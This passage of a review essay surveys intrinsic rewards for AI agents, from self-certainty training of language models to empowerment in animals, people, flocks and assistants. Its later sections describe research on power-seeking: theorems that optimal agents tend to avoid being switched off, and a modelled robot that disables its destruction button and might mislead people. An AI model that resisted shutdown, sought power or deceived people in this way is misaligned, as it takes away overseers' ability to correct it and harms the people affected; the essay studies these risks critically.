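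He et al. see more promise in rewards from outside the model's own probabilities, such as those from running a program or checking a proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses an external tool to correct popular wrong answers before they gain more votes. These fixes will probably scale better, but they reintroduce an external checker. Other researchers are still trying to repair the internal signals. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), for example, uses only selected parts of the self-certainty signal. The question of when label-free training works "remains unsettled" (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026).

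### Random rewards

A gain from an internal reward does not by itself show that the reward was informative. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, notes that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

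It describes three competing explanations. The first is clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a proportional limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but clipping can favour the model's existing habits, and this model had a useful habit of reasoning in computer code.

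Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The third explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. The argument for it is that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

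Contamination would explain why the gains mostly disappeared on newer problems, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which cannot trigger recall of any test problem. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt alone can bring out behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

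These findings weaken the evidence from Qwen's mathematics models in particular, on which both Zuo and Shafayat relied. Zhao's results are less affected. When Zhao and colleagues gave the general 3-billion-parameter model random rewards, its performance fell sharply, so its gains from self-certainty did depend on the signal. Researchers should compare any new internal reward with random rewards in the same way, using more than one family of models and problems newer than the models.

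### Rewards without an environment

Self-certainty and majority voting are intrinsic in the sense that neither formula refers to a task. Self-certainty applies unchanged to mathematics and code. Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays. But the researchers chose the problems and wrote a prompt asking the model to solve them, and both supplied a good deal of information about the task.

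In these experiments, the model's answer to one problem also has no effect on the next, and no feedback from the environment corrects a wrong answer. An agent that minimises surprise in Tetris has to play well, because blocks keep falling whatever it expects. A language model can become certain just by changing its own predictions, so its situation is closer to that of an agent in a dark room. The collapses are therefore strong evidence against confidence as a lasting substitute for a checker, but little evidence about empowerment or other rewards that depend on the effects of actions.

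Curiosity has a different role in this field, supplementing the checker. Models trained with a checker often settle too early on a few ways of answering. To counter this, *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words, and another for disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward. The paper's analysis shows that the perplexity bonus penalises overconfident errors and encourages variety among right answers. Perplexity alone would be a poor substitute for the checker, since gibberish has very high perplexity. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead encourages answers that differ in the model's internal representations, and leaves open how to encourage exploration without a checker while avoiding reward hacking.

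Zhao and colleagues' results from combining self-certainty with a checker suggest that the order matters. Averaging the two signals did slightly worse than using the checker alone. Training first on self-certainty and then with the checker reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for the same amount of training with the checker throughout. The gap is only 14 problems, but it is some evidence for the weak thesis, with the intrinsic reward serving as preparation for the task-specific one.

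Language-model agents that use tools act in an environment that responds to them. A command may change a file or return an error, which affects what the agent can do next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to use text records of these interactions to estimate how much information an agent's actions carry about later states. The estimate resembles the effective empowerment of the SEE agent in Crafter, with commands in place of skills, so an agent scores zero if all its commands return the same error.

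The paper proposes this quantity as a measure of an agent's capability, arguing that if rewards are spread evenly over possible outcomes, an agent with more influence over events will earn more on average. However, real tasks usually reward only a few outcomes. Unlike empowerment itself, the estimate is based on the actions an agent actually takes, so an agent that reliably chose the one best command in every state would also score zero.

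## Comparisons with animals and people

Nobody writes a reward function for a rat, yet rats cope with a wide range of surroundings. Advocates of intrinsic rewards often cite animals as evidence that machines could do without task rewards too. The argument has three steps:

1. Organisms seldom receive a task from anyone.
2. They adapt well anyway.
3. Generic drives, such as curiosity or a desire for control, are therefore enough to produce adaptive behaviour.

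Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that an animal has one permanent objective, such as occupying as many future paths as it can. As evidence, they note that rats will explore a maze rather than stay in a cage with free food, monkeys give up rewards for information that earns them nothing, and zebrafish keep moving even when every location is equally rewarding. On this account, thirst is a temporary drive that serves the objective, and walking to a particular well is a goal that serves that drive.

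Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that without a single objective at the top, every goal would need a higher goal to explain it, without end. But natural selection also ends the regress. An animal drinks because it is thirsty, and it gets thirsty because ancestors that got thirsty survived. The researchers also argue that a reward-maximising animal would settle into a few repetitive patterns, like a simulated ant that is rewarded for speed to the right and only runs right. But the ant's reward is unusually narrow. An animal with fixed rewards for food, water and warmth would do different things as its needs changed.

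### What evolution supplied

Organisms have a task, unless a task has to come from a person. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, so in terms of the optimal reward problem, evolution plays the role of the designer, reproduction is the goal, and the animal's drives are the rewards. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, explains in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* why "reproduce" would not work as a drive. At birth, a human is about 100 billion neural clock cycles away from reproducing, which is much too far ahead to plan for, so the brain needs a substitute that gives feedback sooner.

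Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a substitute for reproduction. Cannell quotes their examples: sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. But a more specific drive would explain the bacterium's behaviour equally well. It swims towards sugar because it has receptors for sugar, without needing to work out how many places it could reach. Hunger, thirst and pain are also substitutes for reproduction, and they look much more like task rewards than empowerment because each responds to one particular condition of the body.

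The claim that animals adapt well also needs qualifying, because they are adapted mainly to the conditions in which their ancestors lived. For example, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to lead them to the sea but now sometimes leads them towards hotels. The species alive today are also a biased sample, since most species that ever lived are extinct.

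Animals have both generic and specific drives, so their success cannot show that the generic ones are enough. A proper test would remove a specific drive and leave the rest. People born unable to feel pain come close to this. They can explore and control things like anyone else, but as children they often bite their tongues, burn themselves and damage their joints without noticing. An agent that maximised empowerment with perfect foresight would protect its hands, because an injured hand limits what it can do later. Small children don't have that foresight, but pain normally makes them protect their hands anyway.

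Salge and colleagues propose a more cautious version of the hypothesis, in which organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. This allows hunger and pain to guide behaviour at other times. Researchers can look for evidence of this by watching people and animals that have no obvious task.

### Agents that resemble human players

An early comparison used recordings of people playing video games. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) collected over 2 billion steps of play from up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft, 26 agent-game pairs in total. They shrank every screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then measured an agent's similarity to people as the number of distinct screens both had seen divided by the number either had seen.

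An agent's similarity to people correlated most strongly with the variety of screens it saw, or input entropy (0.89), followed by information gain (0.79), task reward (0.67) and empowerment (0.66). Two of the three intrinsic measures therefore correlated with human similarity more strongly than task reward did, and the third, empowerment, did so about as strongly.

These correlations are high, but no agent was very similar to people. The largest overlap in any game was 3.5%, and in Montezuma's Revenge it was 1.2%. One of the seven agents never pressed a button, so it scored at or near the bottom on every measure, which probably raised all the correlations. Matusch and colleagues did not know what instructions the human players had received. In Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, the most human-like agents were those trained on both curiosity and the game score, so even these results support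 a mixture of rewards over curiosity alone.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without a score or any stated aim. People who unlocked more achievements also tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but information gain had no consistent relationship with achievements.

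Part of this relationship follows from how the researchers measured empowerment. They estimated it for each state from the results of the player's actions there, then added up the estimates. A player who reaches more states and tries more actions therefore tends to have a higher total, whatever their motive. Crafter also awards an achievement for every meaningful change the player can control, so the two measures overlap.

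The players also probably had a task in mind. Many already knew what a pickaxe was for, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before. Some children set goals aloud ("I need meat!"). Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who expressed goals in a larger share of their remarks unlocked more achievements per game (correlation 0.8). Ten children are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that people given no task may invent one.

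### Why a correlation does not reveal the motive

Taxi drivers who earn more also tend to visit more streets. Looking for fares produces this pattern, so it doesn't show that the drivers are trying to visit streets.

Lidayan and colleagues' agents show that this problem is real. The researchers knew each agent's objective, but an observer who inferred it from the agent's entropy and empowerment would have got it wrong. An agent trained on an engineered reward for achievements and health reached about the same entropy and empowerment as NovelD, an agent rewarded for moving from familiar to new situations. APT, an agent rewarded for entropy, had lower entropy than either, perhaps because its reward used a different description of the states.

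Different intrinsic rewards are also hard to tell apart. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, note that separate experiments have found that human exploration fits novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment. They simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in randomly generated mazes. In plain mazes, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain discovered new places at almost the same rate, so watching a person explore such a maze would reveal little about which of the three they sought.

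The agents behaved differently in more structured mazes, some of which had many one-way passages leading back to the same room. Agents seeking surprise or information gain tried every passage and kept ending up in that room, while novelty seekers learned to avoid it and found new places faster. An earlier experiment had found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration, but its environment resembled a single long corridor with many ways back to the start. In the simulations, novelty was among the best rewards in such a corridor and among the worst in a maze with many branches. Gruaz and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the human experiment in a branching maze. If people still sought novelty there, even though it served them badly, that would be much stronger evidence that they want novelty itself.

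### Infants, children and controllable machines

A more direct test is to vary how much control a person has and see whether they care. In experiments from the 1970s, researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make it move. In related experiments, babies turned their heads to set off a mobile or a pattern of lights, and kept doing so even once they only glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when their movements reliably caused the effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did. This is good evidence that babies enjoy control itself, since the sight was the same in both cases.

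Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, review these experiments and add their own, with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines, each with three slots. When someone put a star in a slot, the machine turned it into another star. The new star's size was always the same on one machine, depended on the slot on another, and was random on the third. On the machine whose slots control the size, choosing a slot conveys log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, about the outcome, compared with 0 bits on the other two. An empowerment seeker should therefore prefer that machine and be indifferent between the others.

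When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the one with controllable variety. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of the adults chose it, but 31% of the children did, slightly below chance.

This result fits poorly with the idea that empowerment drives children's play. The children preferred control when a task required it, but showed no clear preference when they were free to do as they liked. A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used one machine that controlled size and varied brightness at random, and another that did the reverse. Most participants chose the size machine to make things bigger and the brightness machine to make them brighter. Yiu and colleagues have shown convincingly that children can recognise which features they control, but this ability is useful to any agent with a goal,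 so it does not establish that children seek control for its own sake. Choosing a machine after watching someone else use it may also be a poor measure of what children enjoy doing.

### Twenty simulated flies

Brain recordings are another way to distinguish between drives that produce similar behaviour. In an earlier study, researchers held nine fruit flies by the head and recorded their brain activity for 30 minutes while they walked on a small ball in the dark. Activity in one region partly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

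Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained 20 policies in a simulated fly body, each with a different intrinsic reward, and put them on a simulated ball. Four of the rewards were versions of empowerment. Nine of the 20 policies never turned or turned only one way in the test, so many of the rewards did not produce walking even roughly like a fly's. The researchers concluded that DIAYN, the skill-discovery method, matched the flies best overall. The table shows how accurately a simple classifier predicted the direction of later turns for the flies, DIAYN and Never Give Up, a novelty-based method. Guessing would score 50%.

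| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The ratio between the two columns is 1.10 for both DIAYN and the flies, but Never Give Up's values are closer to the flies' in both columns.

The case for DIAYN also relies on two other similarities. In the flies, the difference in activity between the two halves of the region tracked turning, and their sum tracked forward speed. Kutscher and colleagues found a similar pattern in the trained DIAYN network but little of it in an untrained one. DIAYN's skills differed in how strongly they favoured left or right, as individual flies did. One fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right. The researchers suggest that such differences help a population of flies cover more ground.

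Part of the variation, however, may come from small asymmetries in how the flies were mounted on the ball. DIAYN also has an advantage in the prediction test because its network constantly receives a fixed code for each skill. If one skill mostly turns left, a classifier can predict its turns by detecting the code, without finding anything like a plan. The researchers trained each policy only once, so another run might change the ranking. They also gave every policy seven ready-made actions, including left and right turns, with leg movements based on recordings of real flies. The study therefore tests what might choose among a fly's movements and leaves open whether an intrinsic reward could produce them.

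### Cannell and Byrnes on human drives

Cannell thinks that empowerment explains much of human motivation, including curiosity, fun and the desire for knowledge, power and status. All of these tend to increase what a person can do later. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, since organisms that sought only empowerment would never mate, and for the empathy and love that bind people to family and allies. (He goes on to argue that AI should empower people, which is a separate question.)

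In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that people often do empowering things but disagrees with Cannell about why. People might have an innate drive to do these things, might have learned from experience that they are useful, or might have worked this out or learned it from others. Byrnes and Cannell agree that all of these happen but disagree about particular cases, such as fun, which Byrnes considers innate and Cannell thinks probably emerges from more general drives.

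Byrnes's strongest point is that an empowerment drive can only motivate an animal to do what it already expects to be empowering. Young animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, so they have no apparent reason to expect the practice to be useful. Newborn babies make stepping movements long before they can walk. Simulations by Gruaz and colleagues also support this point. Their empowerment seekers explored poorly because they treated unknown places as offering little control. Cannell regards curiosity as a means to empowerment, but an agent will be curious for that reason only if it expects learning more to increase its control.

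Byrnes also imagines two learning algorithms with identical bodies. One has only a generic empowerment reward, and the other also has specific rewards for a few useful behaviours, such as standing. He expects the second to learn faster and more reliably, especially early on, and infers that evolution would have built brains with such specific rewards. He did not test this, but it is consistent with the finding that humanoid controllers learned better with recordings of human movement than without them. The specific rewards would have to be good ones. The shaping rewards for self-driving cars were often bad, but evolution had many generations to remove bad rewards.

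Cannell replies that the brainstem has no room for a separate reward for everything people can learn to do. Byrnes agrees, and gives ballet and touch-typing as examples of skills that have no reward of their own. Cannell accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, because someone who maximised it would never spend $100 on a nice meal. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how much of human motivation comes from empowerment and how much from specific innate rewards. Byrnes's account is more convincing for newborns, who know least about what will give them control. Cannell's works better for skills too recent for evolution to have rewarded, although people could also learn to type because their job requires it.

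## What agents seeking control do to other agents and people

Most of the agents described so far were alone in their environments. When several agents share an environment, one agent's actions can limit what another can do, and an agent rewarded only for its own control has no reason to avoid limiting others.

### Other agents as noise

Shah and colleagues extended empowerment to groups by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future observations and everyone else's actions as noise. With one action and one sensed quantity, an agent's empowerment in bits becomes

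½ log₂(1 + *g*²*P*/(σ² + *h*²*P*′))

where *g*, *P* and σ² are the agent's gain, power and sensor noise, *P*′ is the other agent's power, and *h* is how strongly the other agent's actions affect what this one senses. If *g*²*P* is three times σ², an agent on its own has 1 bit. If a neighbour's actions add twice as much noise as the sensor does, the agent has 0.5 bits.

An agent with several actions has to divide its imagined power among them, and the best division depends on how the other agents have divided theirs. The program takes the agents in turn, finds each one's best division by water-filling while holding the rest fixed, and repeats until the divisions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain empowerment by changing its own division alone. The agents never communicate or agree on a plan. To choose a real action, each agent moves towards higher empowerment,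 assuming that the others do nothing.

### Two pendulums and a flock

The first experiment joined the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent sought influence over its own pendulum's angle 1.3 seconds later. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to rise to the top and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. Pendulums with motors of similar strength could rise together, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than one that dominated its partner.

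The stronger agent's objective did not mention its partner, so holding the partner down was a side effect. Shah and colleagues then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum reached the top over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not rise when both agents were self-interested.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. With only this tendency, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and the agents' average empowerment fell because any agent that turned away was drawn back to its neighbours' heading. When each agent could also steer to maximise influence over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

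In a variant with 100 agents, 99 followers maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The followers lined up with one another and the leader travelled against them. This is probably the flock's equivalent of the upright pendulum, since a small turn by an agent facing against its neighbours grows as they pull it round. Even this helpful objective left the followers, whose own empowerment it didn't include, with much less freedom to turn.

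These simulations show that agents seeking control for themselves can produce organised group behaviour, but the form of that behaviour varies. In 2019 Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner simulated agents that kept as many distinct future views open as possible. These agents flocked together and aligned. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference in behaviour partly to what the agents sense. The designer's choice of sensors therefore also influences whether the group moves in one direction or splits.

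### Power as a means and power as the objective

An agent can also seek control when its reward is for something else. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the highest discounted return available under a reward function *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can't control where it starts. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, while one that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

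The main theorems rest on a symmetry between reward functions. For every reward function that favours the smaller set of options, swapping rewards between states produces one that favours the larger set. For example, an agent at a fork can go left to one room or right to either of two others, and can stay forever in whichever room it reaches. If the three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points per step in some order, going right is best in four of the six possible orders. Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by avoiding it.

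"Most" here counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. The theorems also cover optimal policies in finite environments, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. The tendon experiment is one simulated example of such disempowerment, though it uses a different measure of power.

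The theorems concern power as a means to another goal. A delivery robot may charge its battery and keep several routes open, but it gives up those options once it can deliver the parcel. Its designer can also choose a reward under which switching off after the delivery is best. If the robot's objective is its own empowerment, it has no other goal to give up options for, and being switched off leaves it with none. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create "a general power-seeking agent".

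How far this warning applies depends on the agent's horizon and sensors. A controller whose objective covers only the angle of a rod half a second ahead gains nothing by acquiring money. Money would be more useful to an agent with a longer horizon and broader sensors, and an agent would need both to behave usefully across many tasks.

### Rewarding an agent for people's empowerment

Cannell argues that the same objective becomes safe if the agent maximises people's empowerment instead of its own. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a version of this in 2017 as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Their robot would preserve a person's empowerment, its own empowerment, and the person's influence over it. These aims roughly correspond to protecting people, protecting itself and obeying.

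*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared helping a person by maximising their empowerment with helping them by inferring their goal. In a small grid, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and a robot could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. A robot that knew the goal was one of two places always succeeded, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the robot's list of possible goals left out the true one, it succeeded 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal and the person then stood waiting beside it. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps.

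They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with help from a software copilot. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. The bonus roughly approximated empowerment by measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random simulations. With or without the bonus, the copilot was rewarded for landing at the right site, although it could not see where the site was, so the study tests empowerment only as a supplement to a task reward. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

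Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the calculation practical in larger environments. Their assistant learns two predictions of the future, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that does not, and its reward is

log *P*(future | state, person's action) − log *P*(future | state)

If the action raises the probability of what later happens from 25% to 100%, the assistant receives a reward of 2 bits. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward.

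Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises a lower bound on the reward a person can expect. The proof assumes that the person is roughly rational, can eventually reach every state, and is equally likely to have any of a very wide range of goals. This justifies empowerment when an assistant knows nothing about what someone wants, but it does not guarantee that a person with a particular goal will benefit.

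Ellis and colleagues ran a test closer to everyday use. They trained a language model to suggest code only as far as the programmer's next words were predictable, leaving the real decisions to the programmer. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%, for example, the first two have a combined probability of 86% and the first three 77%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to suggest two tokens and stop.

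Of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's. This is good evidence for having an assistant stop when it is unsure, but weaker evidence for empowerment, because the method measures how predictable the text is and doesn't calculate what the programmer can achieve. Text can be hard to predict without giving anyone useful control, as with a random keystroke.

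### Helping one person at another's expense

The pendulums and the flock suggest a problem that Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) examine in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They put a user, an assistant and a bystander in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

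| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any fall, however small, so an assistant that helped and harmed the bystander equally often would score about 50%. Most of these figures are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, but the 96% is strong evidence. The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander when it moved near the user. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not help the user.

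The empowerment-maximising assistant did less harm when it had more abilities, but Yang and colleagues suggest that it had little reason to freeze the bystander because it already modelled the bystander as moving at random. A more accurate model might give it more reason to do so.

In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward under this objective, and someone still had to decide how much weight to give each person.

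### Wanting things other than options

Even when an assistant helps only one person, empowering that person can conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant should not discourage them from having a child for that reason. The hovering copilot made a similar mistake by keeping the lander controllable and stopping the player from landing it.

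In one reply to Cannell's proposal, a person is forced to sit at a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action would lead to a different outcome, so the person's empowerment would be enormous, but they could not steer towards anything they valued. People also often want less power, according to the same reply. They may want others to have a say, fear that power would corrupt them, or not want a typing mistake to be able to destroy the sun.

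Cannell's defence is that nearly all long-term goals require power, and that the values that conflict with empowerment are the ones most likely to change. Turner and colleagues' theorems partly support the first claim. But people acquire options so that they can use some of them, and an assistant that keeps resisting when its user tries to do so has failed, even if the user's values might later change.

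### Measuring power by what people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that avoids some of these problems. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates *C*, the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. With the exponent they recommend, the person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

summed over all possible goals. The estimates come from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. This seems to answer the encrypted box. If the box had eight outcomes and the person understood it, they could achieve any of them and would have 3 bits of power. If they could only guess, each *C* would be 1/8 and their power would be −3 bits, whereas ordinary empowerment is 3 bits in both cases.

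The measure also discourages a robot from offering too many choices. Suppose someone picks the option they intend 60% of the time from a menu of six, which gives them 1.1 bits of power. If they did so only 28% of the time from a menu of twenty, their power would fall to 0.6 bits. For similar reasons, a robot may ask for confirmation before it carries out an order that could be a mistake.

To protect bystanders, Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers as

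−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the score is negative however powerful the other becomes. An assistant could therefore not justify trapping a bystander in this position by helping its user more.

Their robot would still seek some power for itself as a means to its goal. In one of their models, it usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because people could do less if it were permanently lost. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them achieve more. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which tests a related objective in a grid world, argues that such effects may not be undesirable because they occur only when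 they increase total human power. That defence holds only if the measure is right, which is the point in dispute. The paper calls for independent attempts to find its flaws.

Researchers can also test support for human agency without making it an objective. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for example, includes questions from simulated students who ask for guidance but not the answer, and an assistant scores well if it helps them work out the answer themselves.

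The couple who want a child are still a problem for Heitzig and Potham's measure, because it counts the goals they have given up as well as the one they chose. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could learn which goals people are likely to have and give those more weight. This would help the couple, but the robot would then have to infer what people want, as the assistants in Du and colleagues' grid did when they put blocks on the goal.
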